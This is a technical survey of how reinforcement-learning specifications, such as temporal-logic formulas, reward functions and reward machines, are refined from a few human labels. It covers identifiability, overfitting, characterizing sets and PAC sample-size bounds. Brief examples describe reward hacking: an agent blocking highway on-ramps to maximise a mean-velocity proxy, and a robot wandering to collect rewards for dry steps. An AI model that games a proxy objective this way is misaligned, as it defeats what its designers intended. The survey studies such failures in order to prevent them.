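# Identifiability and overfitting when refining task specifications from few human examples

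## Why many specifications fit a handful of labelled examples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Someone has to decide what earns a high score, often by first writing the task down as a specification. The specification can be a reward function, which scores behaviour directly, or a formula in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how events unfold over time. Software then turns the formula into a score.

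First attempts at a specification are often wrong or too loose. A person who watches the trained agent can usually see that something is off, even without being able to write the correct formula. Researchers have therefore built methods that ask people to judge whether each run was acceptable. A learning program (the learner) then revises the specification until it agrees with those judgements. People give only a few judgements, so a great many revisions can fit them. Identifiability concerns whether the judgements single out one specification. Overfitting occurs when the learner's specification matches every judgement it received but misjudges other behaviour.

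### How a specification trains an agent

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, sets out the standard model. An environment has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state, possibly at random. The policy is the agent's rule for picking: it maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward function r attaches a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over an episode of H steps. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return,

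J(π) = E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1 and the expectation covers the episodes that π produces.

A formula is written in terms of basic facts, or atomic propositions, such as "the robot is at the goal", rather than states. A labelling function lists which of these facts hold in each state, so each episode produces a trace, which records the facts that hold at each step. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) define a logical specification as a function that returns true or false for each trajectory, and the training problem as finding the policy with the highest probability of "true". The simplest matching reward is 1 at the end of an accepted episode and 0 otherwise, so that expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

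That is one of four ways to use a formula that Bacchiani distinguishes. The formula can be a test applied after training that does not affect the reward, a source of reward at the end of the episode, a running signal that measures progress towards acceptance, or a monitor beside the learner that adds to the agent's state or blocks some of its actions. The choice matters later because a faulty clause can do harm only through whatever connects it to the agent.

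### How people correct it

Traditionally, a designer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches it and edits the function by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes this loop as slow and ad hoc. It calls the written function a proxy reward because the function only stands in for what the designer wants. In its driving example, mean velocity is the proxy for good traffic flow, but an agent that maximizes mean velocity may block the highway on-ramps.

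The automated versions need less expertise from the person. In the simplest, the person labels whole traces as acceptable (positive) or unacceptable (negative), and the labelled traces form the sample. In another, the person compares two trajectories and says which is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues model these answers with the standard Bradley–Terry model. Under a reward function r, a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where r(τ) is the return of τ and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Comparisons can also correct logical specifications. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) fits the weights of a temporal-logic formula to comparisons, rankings or demonstrations.

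A refinement is any revision of an existing specification in light of such feedback. Ambadkar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a new specification whose satisfaction implies satisfaction of the old one. "Strengthening" is a safer name for that, since a refinement in the general sense may also loosen or replace a formula. Their method strengthens formulas using the agent's exploration data, without human feedback. It also targets a different fault, which is that a specification can be logically correct but too coarse to learn from, for example because its intermediate target region includes a trap.

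### Reading a temporal-logic formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions using a few operators. Most work on agents uses LTLf, the version for finite traces, because training episodes end. The table gives the condition for each kind of formula to hold at a given step.

| Formula | Holds at a step when |
|---|---|
| p | the fact p is true at that step |
| ¬φ ("not") | φ does not hold there |
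| φ ∧ ψ ("and") | both hold there |
| φ ∨ ψ ("or") | at least one holds there |
| φ → ψ ("implies") | φ fails there, or ψ holds |
| X φ ("next") | there is a next step, and φ holds at it |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step, so a formula without temporal operators constrains only that step. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* that FG p ("p forever from some point on") and GF p ("p again and again") differ on infinite traces but are equivalent on finite ones, where both require only that p holds at the last step.

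### A robot, a goal and a wet floor

A robot must reach a goal. At each step, g is true if the robot is at the goal, and w is true if it is on wet floor. The designer writes the specification F g. A trace lists the set of facts that are true at each step, so ∅{g} is a run in which neither fact is true at the first step and only g is true at the second.

The person watches three runs, accepts ∅{g} and ∅∅{g}, and rejects {w}{g}. The original formula accepts all three, so it needs revising. A revision fits the sample if it accepts every positive trace and rejects every negative one. At least these five do:

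| Candidate | Size | Meaning | ∅{w}{g} | {g}{w} | ∅∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬w | 2 | start on dry floor | accept | accept | accept |
| G¬w | 3 | never touch wet floor | reject | reject | accept |
| ¬w U g | 4 | reach the goal, with no wet floor on the way | reject | accept | reject |
| F g ∧ ¬w | 5 | reach the goal, having started dry | accept | accept | reject |
| F g ∧ G¬w | 6 | reach the goal and never touch wet floor | reject | reject | reject |

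A formula's size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, so ¬w has size two, with one node for the negation and one for the proposition. Neither positive trace contains w, so both satisfy ¬w and G¬w. Both traces end in g, so they also satisfy the other three formulas. The rejected trace has w at its first step and no g there, so it violates all five.

The three right-hand columns show how each candidate classifies three traces that the person has not labelled: a run that crosses a wet patch on its way to the goal, a run that starts at the goal and then moves onto wet floor, and a run that stays dry but never reaches the goal. No two candidates classify all three traces the same way.

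The smallest formula that fits the labels omits the goal. Among formulas with one or two nodes, only ¬w fits, so a learner that prefers short formulas returns "start on dry floor", which meets every requirement the learner was given. All three traces end at the goal, so the labels give no evidence that reaching it matters. The traces ∅{g} and {w}{g} differ only in whether the floor is wet at the first step, which is not enough to distinguish "not at the start" from "not on the way" or "not ever". The designer's original formula, F g, did require reaching the goal. A learner required to strengthen F g would discard ¬w and G¬w, since both accept ∅∅, and the smallest remaining formula of the five would be ¬w U g.

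More labels help. If the person also rejects ∅∅, every formula that fits must mention both w and g and have at least four nodes, and ¬w U g is one of the smallest. Labels for all three extra traces would distinguish the five candidates from each other, but would not distinguish F g ∧ G¬w from F g ∧ ¬w ∧ X¬w, which forbids wet floor only at the first two steps. Those two formulas agree on all six traces but disagree on ∅∅{w}{g}.

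Reward functions have the same problem. Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and the person prefers ∅{g} to {w}{g}. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that this kind of correction is underspecified, because the learner can raise the reward of the preferred trajectory or lower that of the other. In this example, it can reward dry steps or penalize wet ones. Both corrections fit the comparison, but if dry steps are rewarded, the robot might get more reward by wandering around and delaying its arrival at the goal.

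### Why fitting everything is easy

A learner can fit any sample in which no trace carries both labels, and it needs no grasp of the task to do so. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, give the construction. For each positive trace α and negative trace β, find the first step at which they differ and write a short test φ(α,β), made of X operators and a condition on that step, which α passes and β fails. Then combine the tests:

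⋁ over positive α of ( ⋀ over negative β of φ(α,β) ).

Each positive trace passes all the tests in its own bracket, while each negative trace fails a test in every bracket. The result is a list of observed differences, which Neider and Gavran call overfitting.

For the robot's three traces, the construction can return the same formula as a search for the smallest fit. Both positive traces differ from {w}{g} at the first step, so both tests can be ¬w, and the list collapses into ¬w. With so few labels, a formula that merely records the data is also the smallest one that fits it. The two formulas differ once the person also rejects ∅∅. The list becomes (¬w ∧ X g) ∨ (¬w ∧ XX g), which has twelve nodes and requires arrival at exactly the second or third step. It rejects ∅∅∅{g}, in which the robot takes one step longer. The four-node formula ¬w U g fits the same four traces and accepts arrival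 at any time.

This is the usual argument for small formulas, though Neider and Gavran justified them mainly as easier for people to understand. They note that several smallest formulas can fit the same sample without being equivalent, and their method does not rank them. How well searching for the smallest formulas recovers an intended one has to be tested experimentally.

More specifications fit when one kind of label is missing. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that with only positive examples, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts everything. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a single demonstration, {p}{p}{p}, which G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ XX p fit equally well. Learners commonly follow Occam's razor and choose the simplest formula that fits. Gupta and colleagues prefer to ask the designer for an explanation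 in ordinary language, which adds information that the traces lack.

People also mislabel traces. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) therefore describes a search for the smallest formula whose share of misjudged traces stays within a threshold. This is sensible for large samples but awkward for tiny ones. In the robot's sample, the uncorrected F g misjudges one trace in three, so a threshold high enough to allow one wrong label would also accept F g.

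### Three separate questions

Refining a specification from a few examples can fail in three distinct ways: the examples may not determine the specification, the specification chosen to fit them may misjudge new traces, and a policy trained on that specification may behave badly. None of these failures guarantees the others.

**Identifiability** depends on the sample and on the hypothesis class, the set of specifications that the learner may return, but not on how the learner searches. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) says that a set of labelled examples uniquely characterizes a formula if every formula in the class that fits the set is equivalent to it. In one of its examples, the target is p ∧ X p, with {p}{p} positive and ∅{p} and {p}∅ negative. If formulas may use only X and ∧, over the propositions p and q, these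 three traces uniquely characterize the target. If formulas may also use ∨, the traces no longer do so, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too. Theorems establish which classes have such a characterizing set for every formula.

Choosing the questions well reduces the number of labels needed, but not to three. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a learner that keeps every formula consistent with the labels so far and asks about traces on which two of those formulas disagree. In the paper's introductory example, which has only two propositions, a robot must follow each pickup with a delivery before the next pickup. The learner needed 20 labels to isolate the formula, or 16 with a hint in words, and the teacher was a program that never made a mistake.

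Some ambiguity remains no matter how many examples are labelled. If a person can only judge traces that the environment can produce, their labels cannot distinguish formulas that differ only on impossible traces. Roy and Huang give the example of a taxi simulation, where "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and then deliver" accept the same feasible traces because the taxi cannot deliver someone it never picked up. This kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

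**Generalization** concerns the formula that the learner returned. It is usually measured by the generalization error, which is the probability that the formula and the person label a new trace differently when the trace is drawn at random from a stated distribution. This error can depend heavily on the distribution chosen. Suppose the robot's owner intends ¬w U g and the goal itself is dry, so that each step is ∅, {g} or {w}. Of the nine two-step traces, ¬w misclassifies two, G¬w two, F g ∧ G¬w one, and F g ∧ ¬w none, though it is not the intended formula. Of the 27 three-step traces, F g ∧ ¬w misclassifies one, ∅{w}{g}.

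Roy and Huang found the same gap in simulated environments. When they let their learner stop early, 135 runs ended with a formula that was not equivalent to the target on feasible traces. They tested each formula on fresh random runs. Sixty tests exposed 3 of the 135 errors, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that passed these tests had an estimated error of at most 0.2% over 20,000 random runs. Such an error could still matter when a trained agent produces the traces, because the agent does not act at random.

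How the trained policy behaves depends on both the formula and the environment. Suppose the robot starts on dry floor and receives a reward of 1 for each accepted episode. Under ¬w, it has earned the full reward before it moves, so every policy is optimal. Under G¬w, it can earn the full reward by standing still. Under F g ∧ ¬w, the added clause is already true at the start, so training proceeds exactly as it did under F g, despite the person's objection. If a wet patch lies on the direct route, the robot may well produce ∅{w}{g} every time, even though it is only one trace in 27.

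The environment can also make a wrong choice harmless. ¬w U g and F g ∧ G¬w differ only in whether they allow wet floor at or after the moment of arrival. If episodes end at a dry goal, an agent trained on either has the same optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general principle for reward functions. Let D(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and let U(R) be what the designer will compute from R, such as an optimal policy. Even with unlimited data, the learner may choose any R′ for which D(R′) equals D(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. This is acceptable if U(R′) equals U(R\*) for every such R′. For example, potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the optimal policies. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s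 to s′, where Φ is any function of the state (zero at terminal states) and γ is the discount on future reward. With only three labels, the set of fits is much larger than the one that Skalse and colleagues describe for unlimited data.

A policy that satisfies its formula is also weaker evidence for that formula than it may seem. Bacchiani's running example is a small grid world with the specification F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset), where the last clause requires a visit to a reset square after any visit to a square marked "act". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, satisfy the whole specification and earn the same return. One visits the act square and then resets, while the other never visits the act square and so satisfies the clause by default. On traces without "act", the formula has the same truth value with or without the reset clause, so a person who labels only the runs of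 an agent that takes the second path can never supply evidence for or against the clause.

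## Theorems on when finitely many examples determine one formula

The labels discussed so far were for runs an agent happened to produce. Suppose instead that a teacher who knows the intended formula can invent any traces and labels them all correctly. In most temporal-logic languages, even this teacher cannot always rule out every wrong formula with finitely many examples.

### What a characterizing set is

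A characterizing set for a formula φ in a hypothesis class C is a finite set E of labelled traces such that φ fits every trace in E and no formula in C inequivalent to φ does. Learning theorists also call this a teaching set. E is also a characterizing set for φ in any subset of C that contains φ. A class admits finite characterizations if every formula in it has a characterizing set.

Even a learner that chooses its own questions needs a characterizing set. Suppose a learner asks finitely many times whether a trace is acceptable and always ends with the right formula. If the answers it received for φ also fitted some ψ in C that is not equivalent to φ, a person who wanted ψ would have given the same answers. The learner would then have returned the same formula to both people and been wrong for one of them, so its questions and answers must form a characterizing set. Jung, Ryzhikov and colleagues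 (2023), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology*, accordingly treat the existence of these sets as a necessary condition for learning by such questions.

### Eventually, or within n steps

As ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues point out in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026), the conference version of the paper cited earlier, no finite set of finite traces separates F p from every formula that puts a deadline on p. Let Dₙ be p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ p, which requires p within n steps of the start. Whatever finite sample E the teacher writes for F p, some Dₙ fits it as well:

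1. Every positive trace in E contains p. Let n be the largest number of steps that any of them takes to reach its first p. Then Dₙ accepts all the positive traces.
2. No negative trace in E contains p, because F p would accept it. So Dₙ rejects all the negative traces.
3. Dₙ is still not equivalent to F p. Only F p accepts the trace with n + 1 empty steps followed by {p}.

The teacher can eliminate Dₙ by adding that last trace as a positive example, but then Dₙ₊₁ fits. Requiring the learner to strengthen F p would not help, since every deadline strengthens F p.

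A cap on episode length changes the answer only in principle. If no episode has more than H steps, F p and the formula requiring p within H − 1 steps agree on every possible episode. A teacher could then label every episode, but with two propositions there are more than a trillion traces of exactly 20 steps.

### Both at once, or by turns

Deadlines need both X and ∨. Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, give an argument that needs only F and ∧. The target is F(p ∧ q), for example "at some moment the robot is at the goal and has the parcel on board". The rivals are chains of k alternating demands, Aₖ = F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ …))), which ask for p, then q, then p again, and so on. Here is why some chain fits any sample that the target fits:

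1. F means "now or later", so a step where p and q both hold satisfies every link of the chain at once. Each Aₖ therefore accepts every positive trace.
2. In a negative trace, no step has both p and q. Neighbouring links then need different steps, so a trace must have at least k steps to satisfy Aₖ. If k is larger than the length of the longest negative trace, Aₖ rejects them all.
3. Aₖ accepts the k-step trace {p}{q}{p}…, which F(p ∧ q) rejects.

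This argument depends on F including the present. The operator F̂ψ, short for X F ψ, means that ψ holds strictly later. Fortin and colleagues show that the positive traces ∅{p,q} and ∅∅{p,q} and the negative traces ∅{p} and ∅{q} together characterize F̂(p ∧ q) among unbranched formulas built from X, F̂ and ∧. Each F̂ in a chain moves at least one step forward, so any chain with two or more is false on ∅{p,q}, which has only one step after the first.

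They also show that an unbranched formula using X and F has a characterizing set exactly when its simplified form contains no "lone conjunct", their term for a later moment at which two or more facts must hold together, with no X tying that moment to a neighbouring one. For example, F(p ∧ q) contains a lone conjunct and so has no characterizing set, but four traces characterize F(p ∧ X(p ∧ q)), which contains none.

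### The six languages that work

The classification by ten Cate and colleagues covers every language whose operators come from U, F, F̂, X, ∧, ∨, ¬, ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false). The theorem assumes at least two propositions and at least one temporal operator. Over finite traces, a language admits finite characterizations exactly when all its operators belong to one of six sets. The reasons in the table come from the proofs in the full version.

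| Operators | A formula in the language | Why finitely many traces suffice |
|---|---|---|
| F̂, X, ∧, ⊤ | p ∧ F̂ q | one positive trace excludes all deeper formulas, and finitely many remain |
| F, ∨, ⊤, ⊥ | p ∨ F q | only finitely many inequivalent formulas exist |
| F, ¬, ⊤, ⊥ | ¬F p | only finitely many inequivalent formulas exist |
| F, F̂, X, ⊤ | X X F p | one positive trace excludes all deeper formulas, and finitely many remain |
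| X, ¬ | X ¬p | traces that stop early show which operators require a next step |
| F̂, ¬ | ¬F̂ p | nested operators reduce to a few standard forms |

The trace that excludes deeper formulas has n + 1 steps, where n is the nesting depth of the target's temporal operators, and every proposition is true at every step. In the two languages that use this trace, a formula can fail on it only if it requires a step beyond the trace's end. The trace therefore excludes every formula nested more deeply than the target, and the teacher needs at most one more trace for each remaining alternative.

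The languages with finitely many formulas up to equivalence have very few. With two propositions, the language of F, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥ has ten, because F(φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to F φ ∨ F ψ and F F φ is equivalent to F φ. The language of F, ¬, ⊤ and ⊥ has 18 with the same two propositions.

A language with both "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) does not admit finite characterizations. Leaving one out is not enough, since F with ∧ also fails, as do X with ∨ and F̂ with ∨. X with ∨ fails because p ∨ Xⁿ p fits every sample that p fits, provided that n exceeds the length of every trace in the sample. The two formulas differ only on traces longer than any of the examples. The constant ⊥ causes a similar problem alongside X, because any finite set of rejected traces is consistent both with ⊥, which rejects everything, and with Xⁿ p, which requires p after n steps, for large enough n. Fortin and colleagues had claimed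 a positive result for a language containing ⊥, but ten Cate and colleagues report that the proof is flawed and works only without ⊥.

The theorem also rules out finite characterizations for every language with U, though the published proof needs a repair. The proof compares (p U q) U r with formulas Bₙ that allow at most n alternations between p and q before r, but the single negative trace {p}{r} separates that target from every Bₙ with n ≥ 1. The argument does work for the target (p U q) U (p U r), which holds when every step before some r has p or q. Each Bₙ implies this target, and any finite list of positive traces satisfies Bₙ for large enough n. The repaired argument uses three propositions. With only p, q and U, every formula is equivalent to p, q, p U q or q U p, so this language does admit finite characterizations.

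These results give little help with the robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding wet floor. Of its five candidate specifications, only ¬w and G¬w belong to languages in the table, and neither mentions the goal. The other three combine ¬ with ∧ or use U. Renaming a fact helps a little. If the labelling function reports dry floor as a fact d, then d ∧ F̂ g ("start dry and reach the goal later") falls in the first language. Four traces characterize it there, with {d}{g} and {d}∅{g} as positive examples and ∅{g} and {d}∅ as negative ones. The two-step positive trace rules out any requirement for a third step, and the longer one rules out a requirement to arrive at the second step. The negative trace ∅{g} rules out dropping d, and {d}∅ rules out dropping F̂ g. Renaming does not bring "never touch wet floor" into that language, and if the learner may also use ∨, formulas with late exceptions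 become possible again.

### Infinite traces and patterns

A single infinite trace can eliminate infinitely many rival formulas. The trace {p}{q}{p}{q}… satisfies every chain Aₖ but never has p and q together. Labelled negative, it eliminates all the chains, and with the positive trace ∅{p,q} it characterizes F(p ∧ q) among formulas built from F, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥. When infinite traces are allowed, finitely many examples also suffice to characterize each formula built from X, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥. But they still cannot separate F p from all the deadlines, or characterize "p and q together, then r, then p and q together again", where "then" allows the same moment.

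Transfinite traces continue after an infinite stretch. In the trace ∅^ω{p}, infinitely many empty steps come before p, so it satisfies F p but violates every finite deadline for p. With such traces, ten Cate and colleagues obtain finite characterizations for all formulas built from F, F̂, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥. Nine traces characterize the formula about p, q and r above. The general construction can produce a set of traces whose total size is doubly exponential in the formula's size. The result fails if the language also includes negation or X.

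No agent can produce a transfinite run for a person to watch, so Ten Cate and colleagues translate transfinite traces into schematic examples, patterns that each stand for many finite traces. For example, ∅*{p} stands for every trace with any number of empty steps followed by p. Labelling it positive means that all these traces are acceptable, which rules out any deadline for p. Labelling a pattern negative means that every trace matching it is unacceptable. Schematic examples give finite characterizations over finite traces for the same language of F, F̂, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥. Ten Cate and colleagues believe that full LTL has no such characterizations, but they have not proved it.

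A labelled pattern is a much stronger statement than a labelled run. Three patterns are enough to pin down F g ∧ G¬w among all LTL formulas on finite traces:

- (¬w)\* · (g ∧ ¬w) · (¬w)\* is positive: accept every run that stays dry and visits the goal.
- (¬g)\* is negative: reject every run that never visits the goal.
- ⊤\* · w · ⊤\* is negative: reject every run that touches wet floor.

Every finite trace matches at least one of these, so the three labels determine every case. But a person who can supply those labels has already more or less written the specification.

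### Characteristic samples depend on the learner

A weaker guarantee is possible when the teacher knows how the learner chooses among formulas that fit the examples. A sample S is a characteristic sample for a formula φ and a learner L if φ fits S and L returns φ, or an equivalent formula, when given S or S plus any further examples that φ fits.

Characteristic samples, unlike characterizing sets, exist for every LTL formula over finite traces. The proof uses a method that E. M. Gold introduced in the 1960s, in which the learner goes through all formulas in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits the traces. If φ is the k-th formula in the order, the teacher needs at most k − 1 traces, one to eliminate each earlier formula that is not equivalent to φ.

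A learner that orders formulas by size returns the smallest one that fits the examples. For this learner, the positive trace ∅∅{g} and the negative trace ∅∅ form a characteristic sample for F g, because no other formula with one or two nodes over g and w fits both. Formulas that require g by a deadline and accept ∅∅{g} also fit, but they are larger, so the learner never returns them. If the person wants the goal within ten steps, both labels are still correct, but the learner wrongly returns F g.

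Characteristic samples can also be very large. Ten Cate and colleagues analyse a construction that uses automata and gives a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of these samples. Some formulas do require automata that large, but it may be possible to construct smaller samples without automata.

### What a size limit changes

Both impossibility arguments need rival formulas of unbounded size, so they fail when formula size is limited. Written as compactly as possible with X and ∨, the deadline Dₙ has 3n + 1 nodes, and the chains Aₖ also grow with k. Fortin and colleagues show that if formulas have size at most n, three traces characterize F(p ∧ q) among unbranched formulas built from X, F and ∧. The traces {p,q} and ∅{p,q} are positive, and {p}{q} repeated n times is negative. Any chain within the size limit is short enough to accept the negative trace, so the negative label rules it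 out. Every formula in this language has a characterizing set whose size is polynomial in n.

Finitely many traces are enough to identify any formula in a finite class, whatever operators the class uses. If the class contains N inequivalent formulas, the teacher can rule out each formula other than the target with one trace on which the two disagree, so the teacher needs at most N − 1 traces. With two propositions and the operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨, → and U, there are 20,090 formulas of at most six nodes, many of them equivalent. A single trace usually rules out many formulas, so the teacher typically needs far fewer than N − 1.

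When the target is not known in advance, a fixed set needs at least log₂ N traces to identify whichever of N formulas is the target. Each formula gives each trace one of two labels, so m traces produce at most 2ᵐ patterns of labels, and formulas with the same pattern cannot be told apart. The same bound holds in the worst case when the learner chooses each trace based on earlier labels. A characterizing set for one known target can be smaller than log₂ N because it only has to separate that target from the other formulas.

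A formula of moderate size can also need an enormous number of traces. Fortin and colleagues construct a formula from ∧ and F̂ that joins n long sequences. Each sequence repeats the facts A₁, …, Aₙ in order n times, leaving out one of them throughout. The formula has n! rivals, each of which adds the requirement that the n facts also occur in one particular order. Any trace that satisfies the original formula but lacks that order contains every other order, so each positive example eliminates at most one rival. For n = 10, the formula mentions about 900 facts and needs at least 3,628,800 positive traces. It belongs to the first language in the table, so it has a characterizing set, but the set is too large for a person to label. Guarantees that tolerate a small probability of error are more realistic, though they need a separate sample-size analysis.

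### When ambiguity is harmless

Exact identification is often unnecessary for training. If two formulas agree on every trace the environment allows, as in the taxi example, each policy has the same expected return under both, so the optimal policies are the same. For example, F g and F g ∧ G¬w have the same optimal policies in a building with no wet floor. But if someone moves the robot to a building where a wet patch lies on the shortest route, only the second formula forbids crossing it.

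For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves in a fixed environment, even with unlimited data.

| What the learner observes | What remains ambiguous about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | everything except which actions are optimal in each state |
| A "Boltzmann-rational" policy, which favours better actions by a known formula | potential shaping, and how reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action |
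| The exact return of every complete trajectory | potential shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | only rewards for impossible transitions |

The noisy comparisons here follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people make more mistakes when two returns are close. With unlimited repetitions, the rate of mistakes reveals how far apart the returns are. Perfect comparisons carry less information because they reveal only the order of the returns. Suppose a safe route always returns 1, while a risky route returns 0 or x with equal probability. The ranking 0 < 1 < x is the same for x = 1.5 and x = 10, but the expected return of the risky route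 is 0.75 in the first case and 5 in the second. The agent therefore cannot determine from error-free rankings which route to take. Noisy data has this advantage only if the noise follows the assumed formula and people compare each pair many times, so the advantage does not apply to a handful of preferences.

Most of the ambiguity in the table does not affect which policies are optimal in a fixed environment, but it can when the environment changes. Suppose that crossing a corridor leaves the robot dry with probability 0.9 and in a puddle with probability 0.1. Rewards of 0 for dry and −10 for the puddle have an expected value of −1, and so do rewards of −2 for dry and +8 for the puddle. Both reward functions produce the same policies, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching the policy. If the puddle grows until the robot lands in it half the time, the expected rewards become −5 and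 +3, and the second function would encourage the crossing.

Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. For any assignment of numbers to the state-action pairs whose outcome probabilities change, some reward function matches the original policy data exactly and has those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. The theorem assumes that rewards may depend on where an action leads. This kind of redistribution is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and the action. The comparisons in the table also exclude it for transitions that the agent could make during training. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

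### Reward machines inferred from policies

A reward machine, which lies between a formula and a reward function, is a finite automaton whose nodes record progress through a task. After each new fact, the machine moves to a node and outputs a reward. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask what a learner can recover from seeing how an optimal agent acts after each history of facts, without seeing the rewards or the machine's nodes. In their running example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a four-by-four grid.

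If two histories leave the agent in the same place but it then chooses its actions with different probabilities, the histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. The learner gives all such pairs as constraints to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments, and the solver finds a machine that satisfies them. Given a bound on the number of nodes, histories up to some finite length are enough to recover the machine up to policy-equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every history that can occur there, so the learner cannot tell them apart and does not need to in that environment.

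Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the labels as well, so the learner must also work out which states count as the same fact. The learner again cannot distinguish between policy-equivalent machines, each now paired with its own labelling of the states. Histories of length |S|·u² are sufficient, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the bound on the number of nodes. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. There are at most |S|·u² combinations of a state, a true node and a learned node, so a longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that reaches the same combination. For 16 states and four nodes, the bound is 256 steps. As with formulas, a size limit makes the finite guarantee possible. The guarantee also assumes that the learner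 knows the agent's exact action probabilities after every history up to that length, which is far more information than a few labelled runs provide.

Reward machines with random rewards have a further harmless ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proves that machines equivalent in expected reward induce the same optimal policy.

Policy-equivalence, like agreement between formulas on possible traces, is relative to one environment. If the only way from room A to room C passes through room B, the agent's behaviour gives no evidence about what the machine does when the agent goes straight from A to C. Two policy-equivalent machines may differ in whether they reward reaching C without visiting B. If someone opens a door between A and C, an agent trained on the machine that gives this reward may stop visiting B.

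## Sample-size bounds for specifications of limited size

A learner that only has to return a nearly correct formula, and only most of the time, can need far fewer traces than one that must identify the formula exactly. Leslie Valiant formalized this idea, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The returned formula may have a generalization error of up to ε, and with probability up to δ the learner may draw a sample so unrepresentative that it returns a formula with a larger error.

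Sterkenburg (2023) gives the full definition in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. A hypothesis class H is learnable if there is a learner that, given enough independent draws from any distribution of traces, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a formula whose error is within ε of the lowest error in H. The number of draws needed, m(ε, δ), may depend on the class but not on the distribution. If people label without mistakes and H contains the formula they intend, the lowest error is zero.

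### The Occam bound

A three-step argument gives the sample size for a finite class. Blumer and co-authors published the result in "Occam's Razor" (1987), and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the central step. We call a formula bad if its error exceeds ε.

1. A bad formula labels a random trace correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent traces with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
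2. There are at most |H| bad formulas. The probability that at least one of them fits is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many traces, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in H that fits the sample has error at most ε, so the learner may return any of them.

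To put numbers in, take two propositions, the unary operators ¬, X, F and G, and the binary operators ∧, ∨ and U. Let N(n) be the number of formulas with exactly n nodes. N(1) is 2. A larger formula has either a unary operator on top of a formula with n − 1 nodes, or a binary operator on top of two formulas with n − 1 nodes between them:

N(n) = 4N(n−1) + 3 Σ N(i)N(n−1−i), with i running from 1 to n − 2.

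This gives 2, 8, 44, 272, 1,808 and 12,608 formulas for sizes one to six, or 14,742 in total. Since ln 14,742 is about 9.6 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, an error of at most 0.1 with δ = 0.05 takes about 126 traces. The last column of the table uses the sharper expression from step 2.

| Maximum size | Formulas | Traces for an error of at most 0.1 | Error guaranteed by 10 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
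| 1 | 2 | 37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 54 | 70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 326 | 88 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2,134 | 107 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 14,742 | 126 | 0.72 |

With ten labels and formulas of up to six nodes, the guaranteed bound on the error rate is above one half, which is worse than guessing at random. It takes 19 labels to bring the bound below one half. A learner with ten labels may do better than this, because the bound covers the worst-case distribution of traces and the worst formula that fits the labels.

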